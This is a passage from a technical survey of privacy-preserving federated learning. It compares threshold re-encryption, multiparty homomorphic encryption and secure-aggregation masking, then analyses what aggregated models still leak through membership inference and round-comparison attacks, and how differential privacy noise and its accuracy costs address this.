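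Before adding, the aggregator gives each key its own position in a longer ciphertext and fills the unused positions with zeros. Take single numbers modulo 10,000 again, with $\Delta = 100$. Two participants with private keys 37 and 64 encrypt the updates 3 and 5:

| | Common part | Part for key 37 | Part for key 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update 3 | 1925 | 4821 | 0 |
| Update 5 | 1939 | 0 | 2790 |
| Total | 3864 | 4821 | 2790 |

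Someone with both private keys could compute $3864 + 37 \cdot 4821 + 64 \cdot 2790 \equiv 801$ and round to 8. Each upload still has two parts, but the total has one part per participant plus the common part.

### Converting the total from shares

Key switching could convert this total, but it adds error. Nakashima and colleagues use a masking key instead:

1. The receiver picks a random masking key $r_i$ for each participant and sends it to that participant.
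2. The participant computes the re-encryption key $s_i - r_i$ and splits it into $N$ random shares that add up to it, one for each proxy.
3. Each proxy multiplies every participant's part of the total by its share of that participant's re-encryption key. It adds the products and some random noise, and one proxy also adds the common part.
4. The receiver adds the results from all the proxies, then adds $c_i r_i$ for each participant, where $c_i$ is that participant's part of the total.

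The proxies' results add up to $c_0 + \sum_i c_i(s_i - r_i)$ plus noise. Adding $\sum_i c_i r_i$ cancels the masking keys and leaves $c_0 + \sum_i c_i s_i$, which the receiver rounds as usual. The first two steps happen only once, and no proxy sees a whole re-encryption key.

In the example, let the masking keys be 5210 and 816. The re-encryption keys are then $37 - 5210 \equiv 4827$ and $64 - 816 \equiv 9248$. With two proxies, the participants might split them into $1350 + 3477$ and $6005 + 3243$. With noise of 3 and −2, the proxies compute

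$$3864 + 4821 \cdot 1350 + 2790 \cdot 6005 + 3 \equiv 6167,$$
$$4821 \cdot 3477 + 2790 \cdot 3243 - 2 \equiv 585.$$

The receiver computes $6167 + 585 + 4821 \cdot 5210 + 2790 \cdot 816 \equiv 802$ and rounds to 8. It has to store a masking key for every participant.

### Who has to collude

If both proxies pool their shares, they get $1350 + 3477 = 4827$. They cannot learn the private key from this sum, because the masking key could be any number. If the receiver joins them, they can add the masking key, 5210, and get the private key, 37. The receiver and one proxy cannot do this, because the missing share could be any number. In general, recovering a participant's private key takes all $N$ proxies and the receiver.

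An earlier multi-key scheme that Yasuda and colleagues published in 2018 needs only one proxy and the receiver. It extends GSW, which has larger ciphertexts than BFV.

More proxies help only if different organisations run them. In federated learning, every participant needs the average. If all 100 participants in a federation are receivers, they need 9,900 re-encryption keys, and the proxies can collude with any willing participant. A single receiver that passes the average on avoids this, but everyone then depends on that receiver.

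The proof assumes that all parties follow the protocol, so it doesn't cover an aggregator that passes off one upload as the total. A proxy can see which keys a ciphertext involves, which would make an unmodified upload look suspicious, but anyone can make an upload look like a full total by adding encryptions of zero under the other participants' public keys. The proxies therefore have to check the uploads and repeat the addition themselves.

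### When re-encryption is faster

Nakashima and colleagues compare re-encryption with threshold decryption, in which each participant partially decrypts the total with its own key and the receiver combines the results. They measured the computation and estimated the communication over a long-distance connection. Together, these give the following times in seconds for one ciphertext:

| Participants | Threshold decryption | 1 proxy | 2 proxies | 4 proxies | 8 proxies |
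|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.94 |

Re-encryption is faster than partial decryption only with eight participants and one or two proxies. It is never faster on a fast local network, because each conversion takes at least a quarter of a second, while partial decryption takes less than 30 milliseconds.

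Nakashima and colleagues believe re-encryption is better when participants far outnumber proxies. The traffic supports this, because re-encryption with $k$ participants and $N$ proxies sends $k + N$ polynomials, while threshold decryption sends $2k - 1$. Re-encryption therefore sends fewer if $N < k - 1$. The time estimates are less convincing because they assume messages travel one after another, each with a delay of 72 milliseconds. If the delay counted only once per stage, eight participants would need about 0.55 seconds with threshold decryption and 0.72 seconds with re-encryption through two proxies.

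The stronger argument for re-encryption is availability. Participants can go offline after uploading, whereas threshold decryption needs them to come back.

An upload of 8,192 small numbers takes 0.45 megabytes. The total takes 2.03 megabytes for eight participants and would take about 23 megabytes for a hundred. These sizes include room for five successive multiplications, which averaging doesn't need, so a version for federated learning could use shorter numbers. It might also need more noise, because the proxies' noise has a standard deviation of $2^{20}$, which follows common practice in software libraries but is far below what the theory requires.

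### Partial decryptions that reveal an update

The threshold decryption in this comparison has a serious flaw for federated learning, because an aggregator that receives a participant's partial decryption can read that participant's update. In the example, the first participant's partial decryption is $4821 \cdot 37 \equiv 8377$, plus noise. The aggregator can add 1925, the common part of that participant's upload, to get 302 and read the update, 3.

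Ma, Naas and colleagues pointed out this leak in *Privacy-preserving federated learning based on multi-key homomorphic encryption* (2022). Wu, Sun and colleagues found that later federated systems still had it in *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025). If a participant combines the partial decryptions instead, it can read the updates with the aggregator's help. Threshold re-encryption avoids the leak because each proxy adds up its products for all participants before sending anything.

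Wu and colleagues fix the leak with additional ciphertexts. Each participant also uploads an encrypted random value, from which the aggregator builds terms that hide the individual partial decryptions but cancel in the total. They compared this with threshold encryption under one common public key, using ten participants and estimating the cost of a full training run:

| Network | Scheme | Time | Traffic |
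|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 109,386 weights | Common public key | 7.8 hours | 22 GB |
| | Separate keys with the fix | 6.2 hours | 41 GB |
| Small photographs, 1.25 million weights | Common public key | 194 hours | 778 GB |
| | Separate keys with the fix | 232 hours | 1,397 GB |

The fix nearly doubles the traffic. In return, participants can generate their keys independently, which is useful when membership changes often.

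### Decrypting together under one public key

Ma and colleagues chose a simpler remedy, which is also the standard form of multiparty homomorphic encryption:

1. Each participant picks a private key $s_i$. From a random polynomial $p$ that everyone shares, it computes and publishes $-p s_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is a small error.
2. The sum of these values serves as a common public key. The matching private key is $s = \sum_i s_i$, which nobody holds.
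3. Participants encrypt their updates under the common public key, and the aggregator adds them to get $(c_0, c_1)$.
4. Each participant sends $c_1 s_i$ plus noise. Adding these values to $c_0$ gives the decrypted total.

The partial decryptions no longer reveal individual updates, because $c_1$ now belongs to the total rather than to one upload. Except for what the total reveals, the scheme can protect honest participants even if all the others collude with the aggregator. However, if even one participant is missing in step 4, nobody can decrypt the total.

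*Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Hosseini, Chen and Khisti, 2025) removes this weakness with Shamir's secret sharing. The owner of a secret hides it as the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree $k - 1$ and hands out other points on the polynomial. Any $k$ points determine the polynomial, but $k - 1$ reveal nothing about the secret. Each participant sends the others points that encode its private key in this way, and adds up the points it receives. The sum is its share of $s$, and any $k$ participants can then decrypt together.

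A smaller $k$ allows more dropouts but fewer colluders. With $N$ participants, up to $N - k$ can be absent, but the proof covers at most $k - 1$ colluding parties, including the aggregator. The aggregator also has to tell the $k$ participants how to scale their shares, which depends on who takes part. If one of them then drops out, the aggregator has to choose a new group and ask again.

In a test with eight participants, $k = 4$ and a network of about 600,000 weights, one round took 12.3 seconds with encryption and 2.1 seconds without. Fifty-fold compression reduced the encrypted round to 3.3 seconds, with 94.9% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for ordinary training.

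Participants can also join later, but the published procedure lets a newcomer compute the whole private key. Each of $k$ existing members multiplies its share by a publicly known factor and sends the product to the newcomer, who adds the products to get a new share. The newcomer can also divide each product by its factor to recover the members' shares, and then compute the key from them. For example, take $k = 2$, arithmetic modulo 101 and the polynomial $37 + 20x$, where the private key is 37. The members at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ hold the shares 57 and 77. For a newcomer at $x = 3$, the factors are −1 and 2, so the members send 44 and 53, which add up to the correct new share, 97. Dividing 44 and 53 by −1 and 2 gives 57 and 77, and $2 \cdot 57 - 77 = 37$ is the private key.

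A newcomer who colludes with the aggregator can therefore read every upload. The members could prevent this by adding random numbers to their messages, chosen so that the numbers cancel in the sum.

### Noise that participants can remove

Whoever combines the partial decryptions sees the total before rounding. As with published CKKS averages, the error in that total can expose private keys unless participants hide it with much larger noise. The multiparty baseline of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues uses noise with a standard deviation $2^{64}$ times that of the error, which makes every number in the ciphertext much longer. Hosseini and colleagues tested with 60-bit numbers, which are too short for that much noise, so a version with this protection would be slower.

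Morona-Mínguez and colleagues avoid the large noise by having each participant encrypt under its own private key. The participant then knows its encryption error and can subtract it during decryption. For a plain sum, the protocol works as follows:

1. Each participant picks a private key $s_i$. The participants also generate random numbers $r_i$ that add up to zero, one for each of them.
2. For each ciphertext position, everyone uses the same fresh random polynomial $a$. Participant $i$ uploads
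$$b_i = \Delta m_i + e_i - a(s_i + r_i).$$
3. The aggregator adds the uploads, and the $r_i$ cancel.
4. Each participant sends $a s_i - e_i + e_i'$, where $e_i'$ is a new small error. Adding these values to the total cancels the private keys and the old errors, which leaves $\Delta \sum_i m_i + \sum_i e_i'$.

With $a = 4821$, private keys 37 and 64, and random numbers 5210 and 4790, the uploads for 3 and 5 might be 4515 and 9365, and the partial decryptions 8376 and 8543. The uploads and partial decryptions add up to 799 modulo 10,000, which rounds to 8. If the aggregator adds only the first participant's upload and partial decryption, it gets 2891, which is useless because 5210 has not cancelled. The aggregator therefore cannot pass off one upload as the total, which it could do in the other encrypted schemes unless someone checked.

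The protocol was also much faster than the multiparty baseline in tests with 32 participants and 16.4 million weights. The times cover the work of one participant plus that of the aggregator:

| | Own keys, BFV | Multiparty, BFV | Own keys, CKKS | Multiparty, CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 2.6 s | 6.5 s | 2.5 s | 12.6 s |
| Addition | 1.4 s | 2.4 s | 1.4 s | 3.1 s |
| Joint decryption | 2.1 s | 28.8 s | 2.3 s | 37.3 s |
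| Total | 6.1 s | 37.7 s | 6.4 s | 53.0 s |

An upload needs one 42-bit number per weight instead of two 120-bit numbers. This reduces the upload from 492 megabytes to about 86, a third more than unencrypted 32-bit weights would take.

If a participant drops out after setup, the random numbers no longer cancel, so the others have to repeat the setup and upload again. The setup takes each participant less than a second, even with 512 participants.

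### Cancelling masks without encryption

In secure aggregation with masks, every pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three participants have the updates 3, 5 and 9 and calculate modulo 100. The first two agree on 20, the first and third on 7, and the last two on 11. They send

$$3 + 20 + 7 = 30, \qquad 5 - 20 + 11 \equiv 96, \qquad 9 - 7 - 11 \equiv 91.$$

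These add up to 17 modulo 100, the correct sum. If the third participant drops out, the aggregator is left with 26, which still contains the masks 7 and 11. The others can help it remove them and get 8. But if the missing message arrives later, the aggregator can remove the masks from that too and recover the third participant's value, 9. The widely used protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues (2017) therefore adds another random mask to each update, and the others help remove either that mask or the original ones for each participant, but never both.

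Masking requires very little computation, as the timings by Ben Ali and colleagues showed, but agreeing on masks in pairs takes more messages as the federation grows. In tests with up to 200 participants, Hosseini and colleagues found the 2017 protocol faster than their own for small groups but much slower for large ones. Later masking protocols have each participant agree on masks with only some of the others.

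Ordinary masking also reveals the total to the aggregator. *SCALE-FL*, by Brody, Januszewicz and colleagues (2026), hides the total by processing it in a secure enclave, a part of the processor that the server's operator is not supposed to be able to inspect. They report a 1% overhead over ordinary federated learning, but participants have to trust the enclave's hardware.

### Choosing between the approaches

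| | Needed to decrypt | Effect of dropouts | Collusion tolerated | Servers | Who gets the result | Numbers sent per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold re-encryption | All proxies and the receiver | None after upload | Receiver and all but one proxy | Aggregator and $N$ proxies | The receiver | 2 |
| Multiparty, everyone decrypts | All participants | Decryption fails | Aggregator and all but one participant | One | Participants, or the aggregator if they agree | 3 |
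| Multiparty, any $k$ decrypt | $k$ participants | Up to $N - k$ can be absent | $k - 1$ parties, including the aggregator | One | The aggregator | 2, or 3 if decrypting |
| Own keys with cancelling numbers | All participants | New setup and uploads | Aggregator and all but one participant | One | Participants, or the aggregator if they agree | 2 |
| Cancelling masks | Enough participants to remove leftover masks | Tolerated up to a limit | Up to a limit set in advance | One | The aggregator | 1, plus messages about masks |

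In the $k$-participant row, $N$ is the number of participants. The last column counts what each participant sends, including partial decryptions.

For a dozen hospitals with always-on servers, the protocol with separate keys and cancelling numbers looks best. It needs no outside proxy, hides the average from the aggregator and sends far less data than ordinary multiparty encryption. Phones connect and disconnect, so masks or decryption by any $k$ participants suit them better.

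Threshold re-encryption is worth considering if participants cannot return for a second step and several independent organisations will run proxies. But its converted total grows with every participant, so it doesn't suit very large federations, where participants drop out most often. A federation with fixed membership could avoid this growth by encrypting under a common public key, as in multiparty encryption. Each participant would still split $s_i - r_i$ among the proxies, but the total would have only two parts, however many participants there are. This combination would need its own security proof.

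The alternatives also have better software support. Lattigo, an open-source encryption library, includes multiparty encryption, and Morona-Mínguez and colleagues have published code for their protocol. OpenFHE and Microsoft SEAL both include BFV, but Nakashima and colleagues wrote their multi-key re-encryption scheme largely from scratch and tested it with at most eight participants.

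## What the decrypted global model still reveals

At the end of a round somebody decrypts the total, and the encryption does not limit what that person can do with it. Suppose three participants sent 3, 5 and 9 and then learn the sum, 17. If the two who sent 3 and 9 pool their values, they can subtract both from the sum and find that the third sent 5, without breaking the encryption or departing from the protocol.

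Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, write the usual promise of secure aggregation as

$$I(\text{uploads};\ \text{updates} \mid \text{sum},\ \text{colluders' data}) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and the bar means "for someone who already knows". The uploads therefore tell the colluders nothing beyond what they can work out from the sum and their own data, but the formula sets no limit on how much that is. (Homomorphic encryption keeps this promise only against attackers with limited computing power.)

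### Comparing rounds with different members

An observer can sometimes isolate an update without any colluders. Suppose four participants send nearly the same values in every round, and a different one is absent each time:

| Absent participant | Total |
|---|---|
| Fourth | 17 |
| Third | 12 |
| Second | 16 |
| First | 18 |

Each participant contributed to three of the four totals. The totals add up to 63, so the four values sum to $63/3 = 21$. The total without the fourth participant is 17, so that participant's value is $21 - 17 = 4$. The same subtraction gives 9, 5 and 3 for the others. The observer needs only the totals and a list of who took part.

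In general, each round gives one equation,

$$b_r = \sum_i A_{r,i}\, x_i + \xi_r,$$

where $b_r$ is the total in round $r$, $A_{r,i}$ is 1 if participant $i$ took part and 0 otherwise, $x_i$ is that participant's average update, and $\xi_r$ is the error that arises because updates change between rounds. Lam and colleagues solved such equations by least squares in 2021 and recovered an average update for each participant. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, explain that this works if each participant's updates vary little and there are enough rounds. With $N$ participants, the observer needs at least $N$ rounds.

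If the same participants take part in every round, every equation includes all of them, and more rounds never help the attacker separate them. A dozen hospitals that all contribute to every round are therefore safe from this attack until one of them misses a round. A federation of phones picks new participants each round, which gives the attacker new equations, as SuperFL does when it redraws its groups.

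Small groups can also arise by accident. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) points out that dropouts can leave only one participant contributing to a segment of the total, which lets the server read that participant's segment directly. Even in a large group, the updates to some weights may come from only one participant. A language model stores a row of numbers for each word, and a participant's training mainly changes the rows for words in its own texts. If only one participant in a thousand used a rare drug name, the total for that name's row is that participant's update.

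*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) closes this gap with an extra mask for every position. The parties holding these masks release them only for positions to which at least $t$ participants contributed, so the server can't read the rest. However, the server learns which positions each participant changed, and the paper cites work that infers sensitive properties of a dataset from such a list. In the example above, the server would no longer see the numbers for the drug name but would still learn which participants had used that name.

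### How leakage falls as the group grows

The other participants' updates act as noise around any one update, and more participants make more noise. Elkordy and colleagues calculate how much this helps. Suppose the values for one weight vary equally among $N$ participants, with variance $\sigma^2$ each. The total then has variance $N\sigma^2$, of which $(N-1)\sigma^2$ comes from the others. If the values follow a bell curve, the total reveals

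$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{N\sigma^2}{(N-1)\sigma^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{N}{N-1} \ \text{bits}$$

about one participant's value. This is half a bit for two participants, 0.037 bits for 20 and 0.007 bits for 100. For larger $N$ it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$.

For a whole gradient, the bound multiplies this figure by $d^*$, the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, which can be much smaller than the number of weights. If $d^*$ is 10,000, the bound is about 370 bits per round for 20 participants and 73 bits for 100 participants. A second term corrects for gradients that don't quite follow a bell curve and shrinks as batches get larger. Over $T$ rounds, the bound is $T$ times as large.

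Only honest participants who stay until the end count towards $N$, because colluders can subtract their own updates. A hundred participants, 80 of them colluding, give no more protection than 20 honest ones. With one honest participant left, the formula divides by zero and there is no protection, as the subtraction above also shows.

To measure the leakage, Elkordy and colleagues split MNIST and CIFAR-10 among 50 simulated users and trained a neural network to estimate the mutual information. With more than 20 participants, one FedSGD round revealed less than 2% of the information in a batch of 32 MNIST images, and less than 5% for CIFAR-10. Under FedAvg, the leakage was below 0.1% of a participant's whole dataset. Even these small percentages can amount to a whole image's worth of information. The same estimator put one CIFAR-10 image at 1,403 bits, so 5% of a batch of 32 is about 2,250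 bits, more than a complete image. For FedAvg, 0.1% of 1,000 images is equivalent to one image. The leaked bits needn't all concern the same image, and the estimate doesn't establish whether anyone could extract them.

Leakage grew in proportion to the number of rounds. FedSGD leaked less per round than FedAvg but needed more rounds, so by the time a simple MNIST model reached 85% accuracy, FedSGD had leaked 0.11% of a participant's data, compared with 0.058% for FedAvg. Longer local training raises the leakage per round somewhat, but aggregating less often still reduces the total.

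The theory assumes that every client's data comes from the same distribution, and its main model of gradients excludes networks with ReLU activations, and therefore most image models. Mutual information is also an average, so it can be tiny even when one unusual patient stands out clearly. Revealing whether that patient's record was in the training data takes only one bit of information.

### Telling two updates apart in one total

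In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested whether an aggregator can get such a bit from a single round. The aggregator sees the exact total and has to decide which of two candidate updates one participant sent.

A single weight is not enough for the aggregator to reliably distinguish two candidates for a target's local model. Suppose 100 other participants each add +1 or −1 at random, and the target's weight is +1 in one candidate and −1 in the other. The others' sum has a standard deviation of 10, while the candidates differ by only 2, or 0.2 standard deviations. But over a model with 10,000 such weights, the combined evidence separates the candidates by $0.2 \cdot \sqrt{10{,}000} = 20$ standard deviations, so the aggregator will practically never choose the wrong one.

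For the two candidates that are easiest to tell apart, Ngo and colleagues show that the separation is at least

$$\Delta \geq 2\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ the number of other participants. Reducing it to one standard deviation takes $n = 4d$. For the digit network of Phong and colleagues, with its 109,386 weights and biases, that means about 437,500 other participants, and the aggregator would still guess correctly about 69% of the time. Aggregating the model in smaller pieces doesn't help, since the aggregator can combine the evidence from all the pieces.

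The experiments used the first round of training, with 60 to 90 participants out of 100. One model had 210 parameters and predicted income from census records (the ADULT dataset), and the other had 7,850 and classified handwritten digits. The aggregator simulated 25,000 local updates to learn how they vary, picked the two most distinguishable candidates it could find, and ran 5,000 trials. It could keep both kinds of error at about 0.5% on the census data, and it did better on the digits. Going from 60 to 90 participants made little difference.

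Both candidates were complete updates computed from entirely different local data, and the aggregator knew them exactly. Real attackers rarely know that much. The experiment shows that secure aggregation by itself guarantees very little, but finding a single patient's record in a total is much harder than telling two known updates apart. The result is also compatible with the bound of Elkordy and colleagues, which allows over 100 bits of leakage for 50 participants and 7,850 independent directions, since the attacker needs only one bit to tell the two candidates apart.

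### Finding out who holds a record

Kerkouche and colleagues did look for single records. Their attacker wants to know which participants have a certain record in their training data. It sees the global model after each round, knows who took part, and has some similar data of its own. The aggregator could do this, but so could a participant, and neither has to break any rules:

1. For every round, the attacker starts from that round's global model and computes many updates from its own data, half of them with the target record included.
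2. It trains a linear scoring rule that gives high scores to updates computed with the record.
3. It applies the rule to the round's total. Because the rule is linear, this gives the sum of the participants' individual scores.
4. It solves the equations from all rounds for one score per participant.

Suppose each participant scores 1 if it has the record and 0 if it doesn't. If the total is 1 when participants 1, 2 and 3 take part and 0 when participants 1, 2 and 4 do, participant 3 has the record. Lam and colleagues' method would first reconstruct every weight of every participant's update, and the errors would add up over tens of thousands of weights. Solving for one score avoids most of that error.

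In the tests, 5 of 50 participants held the target record, and 10 took part in each of 300 rounds. Kerkouche and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of accusations that are correct with the share of holders found. A perfect attack scores 1, and accusing everybody scores 0.18. The new attack peaked at 0.86 in one setting and 0.79 in another. In the second setting, reconstructing whole updates briefly did better, scoring 0.83 after 20 rounds, but then quickly got worse. The new attack generally needed about 100 rounds, twice the number of participants.

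These participants each had only 25 or 50 CIFAR-10 images. The attack weakened as the number of participants grew and as local datasets grew, since one record in a larger dataset has less influence on the update. A hospital with 50,000 patients is a much harder target, though it may take part in hundreds of rounds.

The same equations can reveal other properties of a participant's data if the attacker can train a linear rule to recognise them. Earlier attacks on individual updates inferred whether a dataset included people with a characteristic unrelated to the model's task. Kerkouche and colleagues did not test this on totals, but they used their method to find participants who poison the model. When the poisoners trained in the wrong direction to increase the model's error, the older reconstruction method identified all of them among 50 participants, with no false positives. Its F1 score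 fell to 0.69 with 100 participants and 0.21 with 200. An aggregator that sees only totals may therefore still be able to identify poisoners, through the same leak that exposes the other participants.

### Reconstructing examples from a total

Under FedSGD, the average of four participants' gradients on 16 images each equals the gradient of one batch of 64 images, so anyone who decrypts it can try the attacks used on a single participant's gradient. The peeling attack on two-layer networks recovered nearly every ImageNet photograph in a batch of 64, but less than a fifth of a batch of 256, the equivalent of sixteen such participants. In this setting, aggregation protects the images only by making the batch larger. It also hides whose images they are, unless their content reveals it.

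A malicious server can isolate one participant's update by suppressing the others, as Ngo and colleagues note. It sends the target an ordinary model and sends the other participants one whose neurons never activate, so their gradients are zero and the total is the target's update. Encrypting the model does not prevent this attack if the server has the public key, because the server can then encrypt any model, though it would still need a participant's help to read the total. Participants can protect themselves by comparing hashes of their decrypted models before training.

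### Attacks on the finished model

People who took no part in training can attack the finished model regardless of how the participants combined their updates. Membership inference works because models usually fit their training data better than other data.

*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a simple test of this kind. Several institutions jointly compute a small set of patterns $V$ in the gene activity of immune cells. An attacker who has a donor's data $x$ subtracts the average $\bar{x}$, expresses the rest as well as possible through the patterns, and measures what is left over:

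$$\rho(x) = \lVert (x - \bar{x}) - (x - \bar{x})VV^\top \rVert.$$

A small remainder suggests that the donor was in the study. The paper applies the test to four possible releases, from individual donors' scores to the merged patterns that secure aggregation would leave visible. Any consortium can run a similar test before publishing a model.

Language models are harder targets than these small models. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares attacks on models fine-tuned on specialised texts. In two of the settings it reports, attacks that wrongly flagged 1% of the texts outside the training data correctly identified between 1% and 7.5% of the texts in it. The best result is several times better than chance. It misses most of the training texts but could still expose sensitive ones, such as medical notes.

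Federations often freeze most of a language model and train only small LoRA matrices. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves an honest-but-curious attacker much less gradient to work with, and proposes an attack suited to such models. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) assumes that even these matrices can reveal whether a particular example was in a participant's data, so it adds noise.

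### Who sees the global model

Participants have to read the global model in order to train it, so in federated averaging all of them see it in every round. The 2019 two-server system is an exception, since each participant can decrypt only its own part until training ends. The designs differ mainly in who else can read the model or the total:

| Design | Who reads it besides the participants |
|---|---|
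| Phong and colleagues, shared key | Nobody |
| *SenseCrypt* | The key server |
| Tseng and colleagues, identity-based | Any other receiver the participants encrypt to |
| Feng and colleagues, functional encryption | Nobody |
| *SuperFL* | The analysis server, and the shuffle server according to the security proof |
| Nakashima and colleagues, threshold re-encryption | The receiver, if it is not a participant |
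| Hosseini and colleagues, any $k$ decrypt | The aggregator |
| Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, own keys | Nobody, unless the participants agree |
| Ordinary masks | The aggregator |

Hiding the model from the aggregator is worthwhile because the aggregator sees every round and knows who took part. But in a federation of 100 participants, 100 other parties see the same averages. If they also know who took part, each of them can mount the attack of Kerkouche and colleagues. After training, anyone who receives the model can run a membership inference attack on it.

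Having participants upload encrypted data for several servers to train on could keep them from seeing intermediate models, but somebody will still use the final model. In *SoK*, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) survey both this approach and federated learning, and find that training on encrypted data can be 10,000 times slower.

### Differential privacy

The usual remedy is to add noise that stays in the model after decryption. Differential privacy defines how much protection the noise gives. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the randomised training procedure. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

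$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_2) \in S] + \delta.$$

For membership inference, let $S$ be the set of all models that would lead an attacker to conclude that Anna's record was in the data. The left side is the chance that the attacker reaches this conclusion when her record was in the data, and the probability on the right is the chance of a false accusation. If the attacker accepts false accusations 1% of the time and $\delta$ is negligible, it can identify Anna at most 2.7% of the time for $\varepsilon = 1$, and 20% for $\varepsilon = 3$. For $\varepsilon = 8$, the definition permits almost certain identification. Actual attacks usually do much worse than the limit, but any protection beyond what the limit guarantees depends on the weakness of known attacks.

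The definition can also be used to grade secure aggregation without added noise. If any two updates that a participant might send count as neighbours, the 0.5% error rates that Ngo and colleagues measured rule out any $\varepsilon$ below $\ln(0.995/0.005) \approx 5.3$ for small $\delta$. Their more detailed analysis found that $\delta$ exceeds 0.1 even at $\varepsilon = 7$.

Before adding noise, each participant has to limit its influence by clipping. It chooses a maximum length $K$ and shrinks any longer update $u$ to that length:

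$$u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{K}{\lVert u \rVert}\right).$$

Take the gradient from the single-neuron example, −1.2 and −2.0 for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. Its length is about 2.37, so clipping to $K = 1$ gives roughly −0.51, −0.85 and −0.17. Dividing the first two by the third still returns the inputs, 3 and 5. Clipping hides nothing by itself, but it tells the designers how much noise they need. For one release, a standard formula sets the variance of the noise on each weight to

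$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\ln(1.25/\delta)\, K^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $K = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.8. If 100 participants train the same digit network as before, the noise in the average is $4.8/100 = 0.048$ per weight, sixteen times as large as a typical entry of about 0.003 in an update of length 1. With 10,000 participants, the noise falls to 0.0005, a sixth of a typical entry. Training tolerates a lot of noise because errors in different rounds partly cancel, but the number of participants still matters greatly.

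Each training round weakens the privacy guarantee. Under the simplest accounting rule, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so 40 rounds at $\varepsilon = 1$ give a total of $\varepsilon = 40$. Most designs use more careful accounting, which gives a much smaller total for the same noise. Choosing participants at random lowers the total further, but only against an attacker who doesn't know who took part. Liu and Gupta don't claim this benefit for their system in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy and an Untrusted Aggregator*, because the server can watch the traffic.

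### Who adds the noise when the aggregator sees only ciphertexts

If each participant added enough noise to protect its update without relying on the others' noise, the total would contain far more noise than it needs. *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator (technical report)* (Liu, 2023) cites a system of this kind that reached 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, compared with 62% for ordinary federated learning.

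The aggregator can add the noise once instead, even though it can't read the total. It draws a random number for each weight, encrypts it under the public key and adds it to the encrypted total. Capano and colleagues require that whoever draws the noise learn either the noise or the noisy result, but never both. An aggregator that doesn't see the global model meets this condition, which is another advantage of hiding the model from it. But the aggregator can subtract the noise if a participant gives it the decrypted model, or if the participants hand over the finished model for it to run as a service.

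Most designs split the noise among the participants. If each of $n$ participants adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$ before encrypting, the noise in the total has variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose three participants have the updates 3, 5 and 9 and draw the noise values −2, 4 and 1. They encrypt 1, 9 and 10, and the total decrypts to 20 instead of 17. Each participant's noise is too small to protect its update on its own, but encryption hides the individual uploads.

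Colluders can remove their own shares. The first and third participants subtract 1 and 10 from 20 and get 9, which is the second participant's update plus only its own small share of the noise. To withstand $t$ colluders, the honest participants' shares must be enough by themselves, so each participant has to use a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n-t}.$$

With 100 participants, the noise in the total has twice the necessary variance if there are 50 colluders and 100 times if there are 99. Dropouts count like colluders because their noise shares are also missing.

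The noise must also suit the encryption. Paillier and exact lattice schemes add whole numbers, but the sum of several rounded bell-curve numbers doesn't follow the same kind of distribution. Capano and colleagues recommend Skellam noise, the difference between two random counts, because the sum of several Skellam numbers is also a Skellam number. With 10,000 participants who each add very little noise, one of the privacy bounds for a discrete bell curve is a million times worse than for Skellam noise.

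A dishonest aggregator can weaken the protection without knowing any share of the noise. If it presents one upload as the total, the result contains only one share. Liu and Gupta describe a related attack on systems that use the same keys for several rounds. The aggregator saves a participant's encrypted update and has a colluding device submit it again in the next round. The participant's data then has more influence than the clipping limit allows, and the noise is too small for that influence. In their system, Aero, every device encrypts the round number together with its update and proves, without revealing the update, that the number is correct and the update is short enough. Without this proof, the aggregator couldn't enforce clipping, since it can't measure the length of an encrypted update.

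Aero is meant for hundreds of millions of phones. A random committee of devices draws the noise shares and encrypts them, the aggregator adds them to the updates, and other committees decrypt the result. With a simulated population of a billion devices and a model with 1.2 million weights, a device normally uses 15 milliseconds of computing time and 3 kilobytes of traffic per round. About once in 100,000 rounds it has to do more, such as contribute an update, which takes 13 minutes and 234 megabytes.

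### What the noise costs in accuracy

Capano and colleagues trained a three-layer network of about 90,000 parameters on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with 100 of 1,000 participants per round. Without noise, federated learning reached 92.3% and 85.4%. With noise and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, accuracy was:

| Who adds the noise | MNIST, $\varepsilon = 1$ | MNIST, $\varepsilon = 8$ | Fashion, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Fashion, $\varepsilon = 8$ |
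|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party, once | 87.1% | 90.0% | 78.0% | 82.7% |
| Participants, safe against 50 colluders | 80.0% | 87.7% | 69.5% | 82.3% |
| Participants, safe against 99 colluders | 15.2% | 72.7% | 13.1% | 59.2% |
| Each participant, in full | 39.6% | 69.6% | 16.7% | 63.7% |

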